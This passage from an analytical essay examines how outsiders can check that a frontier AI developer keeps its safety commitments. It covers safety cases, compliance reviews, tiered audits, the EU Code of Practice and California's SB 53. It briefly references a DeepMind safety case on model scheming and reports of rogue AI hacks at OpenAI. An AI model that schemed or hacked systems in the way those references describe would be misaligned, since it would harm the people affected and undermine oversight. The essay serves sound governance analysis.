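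The claim here is about the developer's conduct, so a log that shows a restriction on day 12 is direct evidence for it. Whether 30 days is soon enough to prevent harm is a separate question, which the misuse case addresses by simulating attackers. Evidence about procedures is often a weak guide to outcomes, because a company can follow a bad rule perfectly, and the UK Ministry of Defence ranks arguments based on it lowest. This objection is much more convincing against evidence further from the conduct, such as a training certificate, than against a log.

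Nancy Leveson's concern that safety cases encourage confirmation bias is harder to answer. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case share it, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one remedy. Two of the reviewers searched every element of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. For the 30-day promise, a reviewer could write a case that the developer will miss its deadline, and look for late corrections, softened forecasts and people who have left the response team. The reviewer would need access to logs and staff.

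Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but accept that they can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise, as the one for the Nimrod did. They also report that critics, including Leveson, have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach. They write that, in practice, organisations adopt safety cases because of their "face validity". Their main reply is that the approach's greatest strength is the mindset behind it, which encourages people to keep examining safety openly.

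That reply is hard to test, and a complacent team could say the same about itself. A better defence of the 30-day argument is that most of its evidence would be worth collecting even if nobody wrote the document. The developer could also keep the argument to a few pages and leave out any evidence that could not have counted against it. These points don't show that companies with safety cases have fewer accidents, and nobody seems to have shown that for AI.

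### Compliance reviews

The developer could hire an independent party to assess whether it follows its own safety framework, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. When they wrote, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review could therefore miss a change in a deadline from 30 days to 90, as long as staff met the new one.

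Homewood and colleagues sort the reviewer's evidence into four tiers, which would look something like this for the 30-day promise:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Structural | An organisation chart that names the person who can restrict access |
| Procedural | The written procedure, and approval emails from past cases |
| Operational | Interviews with staff on duty; a walkthrough that traces one case from start to finish |
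| Technical | System logs; a live run-through of the response to an incident |

In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place but does not delay any actions because of the findings. Because this tests only documents, it would probably have found little wrong at THORP. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts use all four tiers every 12 months, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. This also tests what people at the company do, but only in the cases the reviewers sample.

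How the reviewer grades the company also matters. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning vague commitments into specific controls. Their sample checklist for keeping a safety case accurate after release lists five controls, including two designated monitors and an escalation protocol for the on-call engineer, and the reviewer marks each yes or no. A developer could get five yeses and still take three months to restrict a dangerous product, so for the 30-day promise, the reviewer should record how long each response took.

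Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may go easy on a large client they want to keep, and that employees may say less if they fear retaliation or if their pay depends on the company's success. The paper suggests anonymous surveys, credibly anonymous interviews and reviewers who do no other paid work for the company. Reviews also carry a security risk. In one of the paper's examples, an insider at Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data at Capital One.

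Homewood and colleagues also point to evidence that employees perform better when they expect an audit. This is a good reason to hold reviews, but a reviewer who arrives on an announced date will see staff at their best. Running unannounced drills and checking old logs partly avoids this problem.

### Audits of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more demanding system, in which auditors would examine a company's governance, computing hardware and internal systems as well as its public models. It warns that accurate findings about one system can give a wrong picture of the company, for example when only staff use the riskiest model. It also calls for research on an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine evidence from across the company. The six claims above could be one part of such a case.

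Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and concentrates on one system, and the auditors largely accept what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit cannot detect where the company's practice differs from its documentation, so it would add little to the argument for the 30-day promise.

A Level 2 audit takes months and would help much more. Auditors read escalation logs and decision records, and interview staff to learn whether they make decisions the way the policy says. They could conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. A similar finding about its last ten corrections would be good evidence that staff usually act on time. But the auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are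 typical.

At level 3, auditors would review major decisions, including exceptions to safety rules, as the company makes them. They could see whether executives overrode a restriction and how the executives justified it. Someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Level 4, which aims to detect deliberate deception, adds regular unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers who report certain kinds of concealment.

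Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2%. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for a leading developer to refuse a level 2 audit, and a shortage of qualified auditors is a better one. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026, and higher-level audits possibly during 2027 if investment began soon.

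Outsiders have already found important gaps with less than this. For example, METR found from a test of OpenAI's actual systems that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable models, and the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives them one way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code commits to assessing its adherence to its own safety framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market. It must report every instance in which it did not follow the framework, explain why, and plan how to fix whatever could cause further lapses. This is close to the record of conduct needed to support the 30-day promise, but the developer writes it.

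The code is also the most specific of these schemes about how a developer should be organised. Signatories must define who oversees, manages and monitors serious risks, and must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. One way to meet the requirement to define responsibilities includes having an executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product development.

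Signatories must also promote a healthy "risk culture". The code's examples of evidence include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. All of these would help support the claim about commercial pressure, but they are only examples, and the code doesn't specify what survey score would be too low.

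Developers have to give the AI Office each new version of their framework within five business days, with a list of what changed and why. That makes a loosened deadline much easier to spot. They must also keep records of key decisions to show the office on request.

Whether anyone tests those records depends on the regulator. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) said that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could request information, demand access to models or order recalls. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter wanted the EU AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Without enough inspectors, the office would mostly read what developers send it.

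### California's law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure people carry it out. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

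So SB 53 covers conduct but doesn't provide for anyone to inspect it regularly. An earlier version would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had delayed that requirement until 2030 so that there would be enough auditors. Legislators then dropped it to address opposition, as the committee (2025) later explained. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A $1 million fine is unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw a product that earns that much in a day.

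The law's reporting duties would not reveal many missed deadlines either. Of its four kinds of "critical safety incident", three require death, injury or other actual harm. The law therefore did not cover the OpenAI hack in 2026, an omission that Scott Wiener, the law's author, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer that took 50 days to correct a deployment would normally have nothing to report if no harm resulted.

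Outsiders can check the public parts of a framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing and may have broken the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A watchdog can notice that a public document is missing, but it can't see whether an internal warning reached the person who should have received it.

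A lawsuit can reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations may fail in court. Even if they succeed, a lawsuit examines past conduct, while a safety case has to predict what a developer will do.

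California has since started to prepare for outside audits. Two laws the governor signed on 9 September 2026 set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and require a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both define the audits they cover as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition could include a developer's response procedure. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require a developer to have one.

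The schemes differ most in who looks at conduct and when:

| Scheme | What someone checks | Conduct or documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Homewood and colleagues, minimalist review | Charts, board minutes and public statements | Documents |
| Homewood and colleagues, comprehensive review | Logs, interviews and live run-throughs, every year | Both, in a sample of cases |
| Brundage and colleagues, level 1 | One system, plus the company's own statements | Mostly the model and documents |
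| Brundage and colleagues, level 2 | Decision records, escalation logs and staff accounts | Both, in a sample of cases |
| Brundage and colleagues, levels 3 and 4 | Major decisions as they happen; unannounced inspections at level 4 | Conduct, continuously |
| EU code | A yearly self-assessment of adherence; records on request | The developer's own account of its conduct |
| SB 53 | Published frameworks and reports; conduct if the state investigates | Mostly documents |

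### The offshore rule

Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Its rules require the safety case to show that the operator has an adequate management system, so if the system is inadequate, the safety case is deficient however good the engineering is. In California and under the EU code, by contrast, a developer mainly describes its governance in a company-wide framework, separate from its reports on each model.

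Under a similar rule for AI, Clymer and colleagues would have had to add the missing claim about the developer's conduct to their misuse case, and the six claims about the 30-day promise would fit underneath it. A company could still try to use an organisation chart and a policy to show that its management was adequate, so a regulator that copied the offshore rule would also have to specify what evidence it expects, such as the times from the last twelve drills and every waiver an executive has signed.
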